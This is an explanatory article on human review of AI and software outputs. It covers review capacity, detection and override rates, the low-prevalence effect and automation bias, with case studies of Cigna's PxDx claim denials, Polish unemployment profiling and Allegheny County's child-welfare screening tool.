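# Human review capacity and the oversight of growing volumes of AI output

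## What a human check is for, and how to calculate its limits

In human review of AI output, a person examines what an AI system has produced, such as an X-ray reading, a code change or a decision on an insurance claim, before anyone acts on it. Hospitals, insurers, public offices and software companies rely on this practice, and legislators have begun to require it. It requires enough reviewers with enough time. AI systems now produce text, code and decisions faster than people can read them, so the amount of work awaiting approval can grow several times over while the number of reviewers stays the same. The value of human review then depends partly on arithmetic and partly on psychology.

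### What sign-off is meant to do

Review ends in a sign-off, a person's formal approval of an output before it takes effect. The most obvious purpose of sign-off is to catch errors. It also settles who is responsible, since a named person has approved the decision and can answer for it to a patient, a court or an employer. Finally, it allows a person to refuse an output for reasons other than error. An official, for example, may want to stop a decision that the machine calculated correctly but that would still be wrong for the family it affects.

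One signature does not necessarily achieve all of this. It makes somebody responsible whether or not they read the file. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an opinion piece about American public agencies, warns that policymakers "may confuse human presence with human judgment" and calls oversight that is too thin to work as a safeguard "procedural theater". This is commonly known as rubber-stamping, which means giving approval without a check that could have led to refusal. An approval can be a rubber stamp even if the output was faultless, and a five-second approval need not be one if the reviewer would have stopped at a fault visible in that time.

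### Why an approval rate settles so little

Review capacity is the number of items that a group of reviewers can check in a given time at a given depth. Review coverage is the share of items that at least one person looked at, and review depth is how closely they looked, which can be measured by time spent or written comments. The approval rate is the share of reviewed items that the reviewer lets through. Where a machine recommends and a person makes the final decision, the override rate is the share of recommendations that the person changes. An organisation can calculate all of these from its own records. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that the reviewer catches. It matters most for safety, but it can't be calculated from ordinary records because errors that nobody noticed are not recorded.

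Nobody can tell from an approval rate alone how carefully people are reviewing. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a program that writes and runs code for developers, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes a rate that high as a sign that many users click through by reflex. They may, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the prompts if the other 3% were bad.

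The general relation is simple. Let p be the share of items that are bad, d the detection rate, and f the share of good items that the reviewer refuses by mistake. Then:

refusal rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

The refusal rate alone can't determine p, d and f, because it gives one equation for three unknowns. A rate of 3% fits a perfect reviewer when 3% of items are bad (p = 3%, d = 100%, f = 0). It also fits a reviewer who refuses 3% of items at random without opening them, so that d and f are both 3% whatever the value of p. A third possibility is that 20% of items are bad and the reviewer catches 15% of those and refuses no good ones.

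Anthropic also reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. This shows that they can say no, but it is limited evidence of how well they review prompts, because judging a plan is partly a matter of taste and more plans than prompts may deserve rejection. In a more relevant test, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and most of the paid testers approved it. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, so a long run of approvals may come from habit, fatigue or hurry rather than trust.

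Override rates also cannot show on their own whether a human check is working. An official who changes one recommendation in a hundred may be paying no attention, or may be working with a machine that is right 99 times in a hundred. A high override rate is not necessarily reassuring either, because the official may be changing recommendations that were right.

A reviewer's detection rate can be measured once someone else knows the correct answers. Sometimes the answer emerges later, as when a tumour appears a year after a radiologist passed a scan as clear, but this is slow and counts only the errors that come to light. A quicker method is to seed known errors among real items, as airports routinely do. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require. It inserts the image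 of a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray of a traveller's bag and gives the screener immediate feedback on finding it. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. A precise estimate requires many seeded errors. A reviewer who catches 30 of 50 has a measured detection rate of 60%, with a margin of about 14 percentage points either way.

### An invented example

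This example uses an invented office and invented figures. Five reviewers each spend six hours a day checking items, at 15 minutes per item. Each can check 24 items a day, so the office can check 120, which is also how many arrive. The office then adopts an AI system, and arrivals rise to 360 a day. Two per cent of items contain an error both before and after the change, so there are now 7.2 errors a day. Reviewers who spend 15 minutes on each item catch 60% of the errors in the items they check. The example ignores good items rejected by mistake.

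If the office changes nothing, a queue builds up by 240 items a day. After 20 working days it holds 4,800 items, or 40 days' work for the five reviewers. No item goes out unchecked, so this is the safest course for avoiding errors, but the office gains no extra output from the AI.

With fifteen reviewers instead of five, every item gets its 15 minutes and the detection rate stays at 60%. But because the volume has tripled, 2.9 errors a day get through instead of 1.0.

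Suppose the office cannot hire more reviewers. The reviewers could keep spending 15 minutes per item, check a random third of the items and let the rest through unread. That third contains a third of the errors, and the reviewers catch 60% of them, or 20% of all errors. Alternatively, they could spend 5 minutes on every item. This would catch more errors than careful review of a random third only if reviewers detect more than 20% of errors at 5 minutes per item, and the office probably does not know that detection rate.

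If detection were proportional to time, reviewers would catch 20% of errors whether they spent 15 minutes on a third of the items or 5 minutes on every item. The better choice therefore depends on whether the early minutes of a check find more errors than the later ones. If every minute of looking has the same chance of finding an error that is still hidden, a reviewer who misses 40% of errors in 15 minutes would miss the cube root of 0.4, about 74%, in 5 minutes. The shorter check would then catch 26%, which makes checking every item slightly better. But if the first four minutes of any check go on reading into the case, the shorter check leaves one minute to look for errors instead of eleven, and by the same reasoning detection drops to 8%. Short checks suit items whose errors are easy to see, such as a wrong date or a missing form, but work badly where the reviewer has to understand the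 whole item before any part of it looks wrong.

Triage, which means sorting items by estimated risk so that people check the riskiest most closely, changes the sum in a different place. If the sorting puts 80% of the errors into the third that the reviewers check, they catch 80% × 60% = 48% of all errors. Rushed review would need a detection rate of 48% at 5 minutes to match that. In general:

share of errors caught = share of errors in the checked pile × detection rate

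For a random sample, the first factor equals the coverage. Triage helps to the extent that it raises the factor above that level, but it can also lower it. If the risk estimate is misleading and the checked third holds only 20% of the errors, the reviewers catch 12% and would have caught more by choosing items at random. They could not discover this from the items they checked. Even under good triage, the 240 unread items are expected to contain 1.4 errors a day, and somebody has to sample them to learn whether the true number is 1.4 or 5.

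| Response (invented figures) | Items checked a day | Minutes per item | Share of errors caught | Errors let through a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, 120 items arriving | 120 | 15 | 60% | 1.0 |
| Let the queue grow | 120 | 15 | 60% of those in checked items | 1.0, with 240 more items waiting each day |
| Three times the staff | 360 | 15 | 60% | 2.9 |
| Triage, with 80% of errors in the checked third | 120 | 15 | 48% | 3.7 |
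| Random third | 120 | 15 | 20% | 5.8 |
| Five minutes for everything | 360 | 5 | 8% or 26%, on the two assumptions above | 6.6 or 5.3 |

### Why detection falls

The example's weak point is that it fixes the detection rate at 60%, when real rates change with what the reviewer expects to find. The classic account of why is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which describes industrial control rooms where operators who used to run the process now watched a computer run it and took over when something went wrong. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from 1950 which indicate that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Managers sometimes tried to hold the operator's attention by requiring a written log, but she notes that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

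Bainbridge's deeper argument is that an operator cannot check in real time whether the computer follows its rules, because engineers install the computer to decide faster and take more factors into account than the operator can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear what that verdict rests on. Bainbridge calls the monitor's task impossible. Where a person must check the details, she argues, the computer has to decide by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even if that is technically inefficient. An organisation that does this gives up some of the speed for which it bought the machine. She adds that skills fade without use, so the first generation of monitors may be relying on experience that their successors will never acquire.

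This is a short paper of argument, and much of it concerns processes that change while the operator watches. A person who reviews documents or images sets the pace, and the page stays in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between the fleeting signals used in the vigilance experiments and a screening image, which stays in view until the expert moves on. So the half-hour limit does not directly apply to someone reviewing a stack of files.

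Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people searching an image do markedly worse when their target seldom appears. Psychologists now call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of images that contain a target. In an artificial baggage-screening task, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose four-fold when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when prevalence is 10% or below.

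Professionals also seem to miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* summarises what amounts to a seeded-error test, which Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe ran in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening workload. Six radiologists later read the same hundred scans in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because no patient's treatment depended on the session, unlike clinical work. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the researchers suggest that something like half of the cancers missed in screening might be missed because they are rare, rather than because of a poor image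 or a careless doctor. They also caution that they picked the cases for the study, so it did not measure the hospital's overall performance.

How often people find a target seems to depend on how common that kind of target is, as well as on how common targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If AI output has a 2% error rate, the errors may likewise be of many kinds, each of which a reviewer sees once a year.

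In the invented office, a reviewer who scored 60% on a training set full of errors would therefore probably score lower on a stream where 2% of items are faulty. Triage may gain a small extra advantage because it raises the share of faulty items in the checked pile from 2% to 4.8%, but these experiments do not show whether so small a rise would help. Reviewers also tend to catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves. Suppose only 1% of items are faulty and detection slips from 60% to 45%. Out of 1,000 items, 5.5 errors now get through, down from 8. The public is still better off, but the reviewers catch 4.5 errors instead of 12 for the same hours of work.

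Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets more often, and most remedies have failed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* allows that searchers sometimes fall into the habit of answering "absent" too fast. But forcing people to wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at, according to Becker and colleagues. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases its conclusion on tests of 60 people at prevalences of 10% and 50%.

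One remedy with some success is to insert extra items that contain known targets and tell the searcher the answer afterwards. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a target in 10% of the trials. Scattering 50 of these extra items among 250 real ones raised detection on the real ones, and false alarms stayed rare. But in a further experiment with two different targets, the benefit depended on how often the inserted items matched the target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found no gain in sensitivity from inserted cases over having two people screen. When seeded errors are used to measure a review, they can also raise its detection rate, so the score may overstate detection on days without seeds. Seeds modelled on familiar errors may also improve attention only to familiar errors.

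All these searchers worked without advice. A reviewer of AI output sees the machine's answer on the screen, and people tend to follow such an answer even when it is wrong. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the EU's AI Act names it in its article on human oversight. The reviewer may act on bad advice without checking it against other information, or may do nothing because the system raised no alarm. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought together the experiments on this bias and those on complacency, in which operators supervise a system less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. They explained both mainly in terms of attention.

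In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that explanations of the AI's reasoning make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to make decisions more accurate, and can even strengthen misplaced trust among less experienced staff. Effort spent on verification did reduce complacency. They also cite earlier findings that undue trust grows as outputs become harder to verify. This is a problem because the outputs that are hardest to verify are often the ones an organisation most wants a human to check.

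The strength of the bias among professionals doing their own work is less certain. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the positive results came from online crowd workers judging matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four negative results came from experts doing tasks that suited their jobs, and the evidence was much weaker in the studies that did find the bias among experts on realistic tasks. The survey suggests that participants in many earlier studies had no incentive to check. This is a fair reason not to assume that laboratory rates apply in a hospital, but an employee with a daily quota may have no more reason to check than a crowd worker has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also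 finds that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability.

The evidence on whether time pressure makes people defer more to AI is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology. The main argument against the five-minute check is therefore that reviewers examine less. The study also describes a clean way to measure the bias towards deferring, which is to record the reviewer's own judgement first and then count how often a wrong machine output overturns a right one. A detection rate measured in the first month of use may be too high for the twelfth. Spatola reports from his own research that people who received direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time and later had trouble spotting even obvious errors.

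*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two kinds of automation bias that look identical in an approval log. In weak automation bias, the reviewer follows the machine without checking easily available contrary evidence, which the article associates with negligence. In strong automation bias, the reviewer knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. More review time per item should help a reviewer who hasn't checked the evidence, but it does little for one who already knows of it and still defers.

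## Doctors' sign-off on insurance denials at Cigna

American health insurers pay only for care they consider medically necessary. In many states, a doctor employed by the insurer must review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation of these reviews at Cigna, which covers or administers health plans for 18 million people. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

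### How PxDx worked

The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to find savings, worked with his team to list tests and treatments and the illnesses for which Cigna would accept each one. Software checked the procedure and diagnosis on each claim against this list. Cigna paid automatically if the pair was listed; otherwise, the software marked the claim for denial and passed it to a medical director, one of the company's reviewing doctors. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

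Before PxDx, a nurse screened doubtful claims and a medical director then reviewed them. Former executives said that a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna paid many small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If each denial had required a review costing a few hundred dollars, Cigna would have lost money on them. Quick sign-off made reviews less thorough and also made it profitable to deny claims that the company had previously paid.

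PxDx applied a fixed matching rule and did not learn from data. The case is still relevant to AI because the doctor's role is the same with either kind of software. The software recommends a denial, which takes effect once the doctor signs. A fixed rule is easier to supervise because it gives the same answer whenever the codes are the same, so a doctor who has examined the rule for one test knows how the software will treat every claim for that test. A learned model may be right about one claim and wrong about a very similar one, which makes approving claims in batches harder to justify.

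### The time that real review would take

Signing off on 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and 25,000 hours at five minutes each. The table converts these totals into numbers of full-time doctors, assuming each works 320 hours in two months and does nothing else.

| Time per denial | Hours for 300,000 denials | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds (50 in ten seconds) | 17 | 0.05 |
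| 1.2 seconds (reported average) | 100 | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 78 |

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, a second more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. If the overall figure covers the same two months, these three doctors signed nearly nine-tenths of the denials. The first doctor's denials would have taken 40 hours at the average pace and more than 10,000 hours at five minutes per claim. Cigna sent its directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each denial manually would mean hiring many more medical directors, which he called inefficient.

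### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that the outlet's reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a longer defence later published on its website, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening, each of which is medically necessary only for certain diagnoses. It accepts more than 200 diagnoses for vitamin D tests. Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims.

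These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, about 5 million claims went through PxDx in those two months. Cigna was practising triage in the sense used earlier, with software clearing 94% of the claims and doctors receiving the rest. Doctors still received far more claims than they could review in the time they reportedly spent.

Cigna also says the review happens after treatment, so a denial affects who pays and does not prevent care. A doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected diagnosis code, or appeal. The company says most patients owe nothing extra because in-network providers should not bill them for the denied amount. Savings go to the employers and other clients who fund the plans, and medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

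In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes and is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". In its formal answer to a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna (2025) again denied that the process is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Cigna is right that PxDx is not machine learning, but a fixed matching rule is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. The admission is more important than the label because, according to the patients who sued, Cigna's plans leave decisions about medical necessity to a doctor.

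The parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in the same lawsuit, contains Cigna's fullest account of the doctors' role. Cigna says medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". It argues that directors could work efficiently because the coverage policies already summarised the medical evidence. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no alternative in the filing.

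Cigna says it modelled PxDx largely on how Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, handles claims with unsuitable diagnosis codes. Medicare denies such claims administratively, whereas Cigna has a doctor review them and discuss them with the treating physician on request. ProPublica points out that the Medicare system does not reject payment on medical grounds. An administrative denial over a code does not imply that a doctor has considered the patient's case, but Cigna's letters did, because they called the care "not medically necessary" and carried a medical director's signature.

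### Whether 1.2 seconds proves rubber-stamping

Time per decision can be a misleading measure of how thorough a review is when the items are alike and software has already sorted them. Suppose a batch holds 50 claims for vitamin D tests, all flagged by software for lacking an accepted diagnosis. The doctor makes one decision and applies it 50 times. At 1.2 seconds per claim, the batch takes a minute, which may be long enough to spot a procedure that doesn't belong there or a claim that was flagged by mistake despite an accepted diagnosis.

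An average can also hide careful work on a few claims. If a director spent 0.2 seconds on each of 99 claims in every hundred and 100 seconds on the other one, the average would still be 1.2 seconds, but the director would have examined 3,000 of the 300,000 claims with some care. To rule this out, an investigator would need the time spent on each claim or batch.

The average of 1.2 seconds per claim, if accurate, is evidence against Cigna's own account, because nobody could read the procedure, diagnosis, coverage policy and other details separately for each claim in that time. A quick look at a batch could at most confirm that the software had applied its rule correctly, and software can usually compare two codes correctly without a doctor's help.

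The information the doctors had is stronger evidence about their reviews than the time they spent. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had persistent bone pain, and a blood test confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill in a letter signed by the director who denied 121,000 claims in two months. The reason for the test was in the patient's history, so if the director had only the codes, studying them for five minutes instead of one second would not have helped. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims marked for denial lacked even basic information such as race and gender.

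A doctor who signs without opening the file has nothing to check the software's answer against, so she defers to it whether or not she is prone to automation bias. If the former employees are right that nobody opened the files, the doctors signed without judging medical need. This conclusion rests more on their testimony than on the timing. ProPublica's figures count denials but not how often a director declined to sign one, so the override rate remains unknown.

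### What appeals can and cannot reveal

Appeals look like a natural way to measure the error rate, since a second reviewer examines the same case. The difficulty is that few people appeal. Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5% of people would challenge a PxDx denial. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal and r the share of appeals that succeed. If appeals always reach the right answer, the share of all denials that were wrong lies between two limits:

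lowest possible error rate = a × r

highest possible error rate = 1 − a × (1 − r)

If 5% of PxDx denials led to an appeal and 80% of those appeals succeeded (the 80% is an invented figure), the true error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. It would be 4% if every unchallenged denial was right, and 99% if every one was wrong.

Published figures for other insurance decisions are nearly as hard to interpret. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients or providers appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. By the formula, at least about 10% of the refusals were wrong, and at most about 98%. These rates can't be applied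 to PxDx, which reviews bills after treatment.

The newsletter also traces a widely repeated "90% error rate" to a lawsuit against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient needs. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appeals succeeded but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers alone, the error rate could be below 1% or above 99%.

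People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the success rate of appeals likely overstates the overall error rate. A successful appeal may also depend on information the first reviewer didn't have. If a doctor's office typed the wrong diagnosis code, Cigna's software applied its rule correctly, but the patient may still have needed the test. Whether the denial counts as an error depends on whether one is judging the software's matching or the medical decision in the letter.

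The lack of an appeal is also hard to interpret. Some patients may not appeal because an in-network provider absorbed the cost. Others, according to the former Cigna executive Ron Howrigon, "will grumble but still write a check". A denial can also be wrong even if an appeal fails. A second Cigna doctor upheld van Terheyden's denial on the grounds that his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. He then went to an independent reviewer, who found, seven months after the test, that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

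A random sample would give a much better estimate of the error rate. If independent doctors read the full files of 400 randomly chosen denials, they could estimate the rate to within about five percentage points. At 15 minutes per file, this would take 100 hours, the same time Cigna's doctors reportedly spent signing all 300,000 denials.

### The law and the lawsuit

HealthLeaders reported that after the article appeared, the House Energy and Commerce Committee began investigating Cigna and a Senate subcommittee began examining algorithmic denials in Medicare Advantage. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. A former Cigna official who helped conceive the programme said his colleagues had thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but that the company's lawyers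 approved it.

In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). The main ruling so far is the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients said that their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna answered that directors did make the decisions, using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd held that the plan's plain language did not support letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He therefore allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duties as a plan administrator to go ahead.

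A claim under California's unfair competition law also survived. It relies on section 1367.01(e) of the state's Health and Safety Code, under which only a competent licensed physician or other health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Drozd reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients allege, cannot even oversee the algorithm. At this stage a court must assume the factual allegations are true, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors worked this way.

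The patients lost on other points. The court dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. It also found that three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had no standing to challenge PxDx because Cigna had presented uncontradicted evidence that it did not use the process on their claims.

Section 1367.01(e) sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, amended the section with effect from January 2025. The act prohibits AI, algorithms and other software tools from denying care on grounds of medical necessity, so an insurer gains little by arguing that its tool is not AI. A licensed professional must make the decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances, but the act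 sets no minimum time for this review.

One argument for that choice is that a doctor can satisfy a five-minute minimum by leaving the screen open, whereas a log can show whether she opened the patient's file. But she can open a file without reading it, and without a limit on caseload an insurer can still assign more files than anyone could read. A court can easily reject a 1.2-second review, but it would have more trouble rejecting the reviews of a doctor who opened every file for 40 seconds.

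The case remains undecided. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named plaintiffs were left by August 2026, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Lawyers were questioning its witnesses jointly for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them represent a class of 3 million members. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

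## Officials who can overrule a score in Poland, Spain and Pennsylvania

Public agencies often use software to sort people by need or risk and let an official make the final decision. In Poland, job-centre staff could change the category that a program gave to an unemployed person, but they changed fewer than one in a hundred. In Spain, police officers can change the risk score for repeated domestic violence that a system called VioGén produces. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline staff see a tool's risk score before they decide whether to investigate a family, and they went against even the tool's strongest recommendation about a third of the time.

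### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, every Polish job centre had to sort unemployed people into three "profiles". *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how software added up points for the answers to 24 questions, with a higher total meaning that a person was harder to employ. Someone who said they had registered mainly for health insurance received 4 points, and someone who expected the office to find them a job received 7. Being a woman added one point. People who scored above 22 went into the second profile, which had access to the widest range of help, and those who scored above 59 went into the third. People in the third profile, about 30% of the unemployed, lost access to most training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs.

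A counsellor could change the profile but had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite a 2015 labour ministry letter in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, which put the share of changed profiles at 0.58%. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once. Both figures can be true because each counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average in 2014, and 0.58% of 234 is between one and two. Many counsellors evidently knew how to overrule the software but very seldom did so.

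One reason was that writing a justification took time and exposed the counsellor to checks by the ministry. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, reports that staff lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to fill in. In 2015, 69% of interviews took at most four minutes. Even a short written justification would have made such interviews noticeably longer.

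Counsellors could also influence the score through their choice of which answers to enter. The unemployed person heard open questions and did not see the list of permitted answers. Homelessness was not on the list of reasons for difficulty in finding work, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" when she thought the main problem was the lack of an address. If a person was willing to commute for three hours a day but only for good pay, the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as willingness. A counsellor who doubted the score was therefore partly doubting her own answers. Her choice of answers could change the score without appearing in the override rate, so the 0.58% understates how much human judgement went into the profiles.

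The low override rate does not show that staff trusted the tool either. In a government evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Under the ministry's manual, counsellors could change a profile if a person's attitude did not match their answers. This presents the override more as a defence against dishonest claimants than as a way to correct faults in the scoring.

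Pressure from outside the job centres ended the scheme. Panoptykon (2016), a Polish digital-rights foundation, objected that the tool was opaque and that its criteria led to discrimination. The ministry refused to disclose the scoring rules until Panoptykon won a court case. The Supreme Audit Office later found the exclusion of the third profile discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the tool could use. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, describe the ruling as procedural, so it did not settle whether the scores were any good or whether the counsellors had checked them properly.

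### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

When someone calls the Allegheny hotline about possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given the call worker a score from 1 to 20. The tool uses public records to score each child's chance of removal from home and chance of another call to the hotline, and it shows the highest of these scores. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the screen shows the label "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still decide not to investigate if a supervisor approves.

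For some time after the launch, faulty database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made up to the end of 2017. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to test whether workers followed the wrong ones.

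Workers investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those the tool had labelled that way by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Of the families they then visited, social workers offered services to more than half in the first group and 15% in the second. This suggests the call workers had good reason to depart from the low scores, although nobody visited the families they turned away to check those decisions. When scores were too high, the workers' decisions showed no such clear pattern outside the highest range.

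Workers could have produced these results without noticing the fault. A worker who listens to the caller, reads the family's records and gives the score only limited weight will often reach the decision that the correct score would have supported. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the glitch if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, which implies that they did not. But they were not ignoring the tool. Among cases whose recalculated scores warranted the mandatory label, the share that workers investigated rose from 58% before the tool's introduction to 71% after it.

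### Why the workers in Allegheny overruled more often

The two override rates measure different things. A Polish profile took effect unless the counsellor changed it. In Allegheny the worker had to make a decision in every case, and below the mandatory threshold the tool gave a score without recommending a decision. Allegheny workers declined 34% of mandatory investigations, nearly sixty times the Polish override rate, but this does not show that they were that much more independent.

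Even so, the Pennsylvania workers' circumstances made it easier to disagree. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the most weight to their access to other information. When the tool miscounted a family's past contact with the welfare system, the correct history was still in the county's records. The Polish counsellor met the unemployed person, but the law did not say who belonged in which profile. The only criteria were inside the algorithm, so it was hard to argue in a written justification that it had assigned someone the wrong profile.

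De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that the workers had time to inspect the records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They ask whether workers hired later would do as well, much as Bainbridge worried about the second generation of control-room operators. Experience can't explain the whole difference from Poland, because Polish staff had also assessed for themselves how vulnerable an unemployed person was before 2014, using legal categories such as age and length of unemployment.

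Overruling a score placed a burden on the worker in both places. A Polish counsellor had to justify every change in writing, whereas an Allegheny worker needed a supervisor's approval only to turn down a mandatory case. Workers may find it easier to talk to a supervisor than to leave a permanent record that a ministry can inspect, but neither study tested this. The Allegheny study examined past decisions and could not vary one condition at a time, so it cannot rank the causes. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the Polish tool, identifies factors in policy, organisation, professionalism and technology that shape frontline oversight, and argues that earlier research had focused on the limits of human cognition.

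### What an override rate can show

An override rate alone doesn't show whether workers are correcting a tool or disregarding it, but in Allegheny the recalculated scores make it possible to compare the rate for wrong labels with the rate for right ones. Workers declined to investigate 43% of the cases with a wrong label. If between 10% and 30% of the labels were wrong (an invented range), they declined 30% to 33% of the cases with a right one. The gap of 10 to 13 percentage points shows a modest ability to tell wrong labels from right ones. Workers still investigated most of the wrongly labelled families, though some of those investigations may have been justified, since workers investigated about 45% of all the cases in the study.

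The glitch amounted to an accidental set of seeded errors. The Polish override rate comes without any such answer key. It does set an upper limit on the detection rate, because counsellors cannot have corrected more wrong profiles than they changed:

highest possible detection rate = override rate ÷ share of results that are wrong

| Share of profiles that were wrong (invented) | Highest possible detection rate at a 0.58% override rate |
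|---|---|
| 0.58% | 100% |
| 1% | 58% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 20% | 3% |

The true detection rate would be lower if some of the changes replaced a correct profile with a wrong one. The limit also doesn't count any errors that counsellors avoided by choosing the answers carefully.

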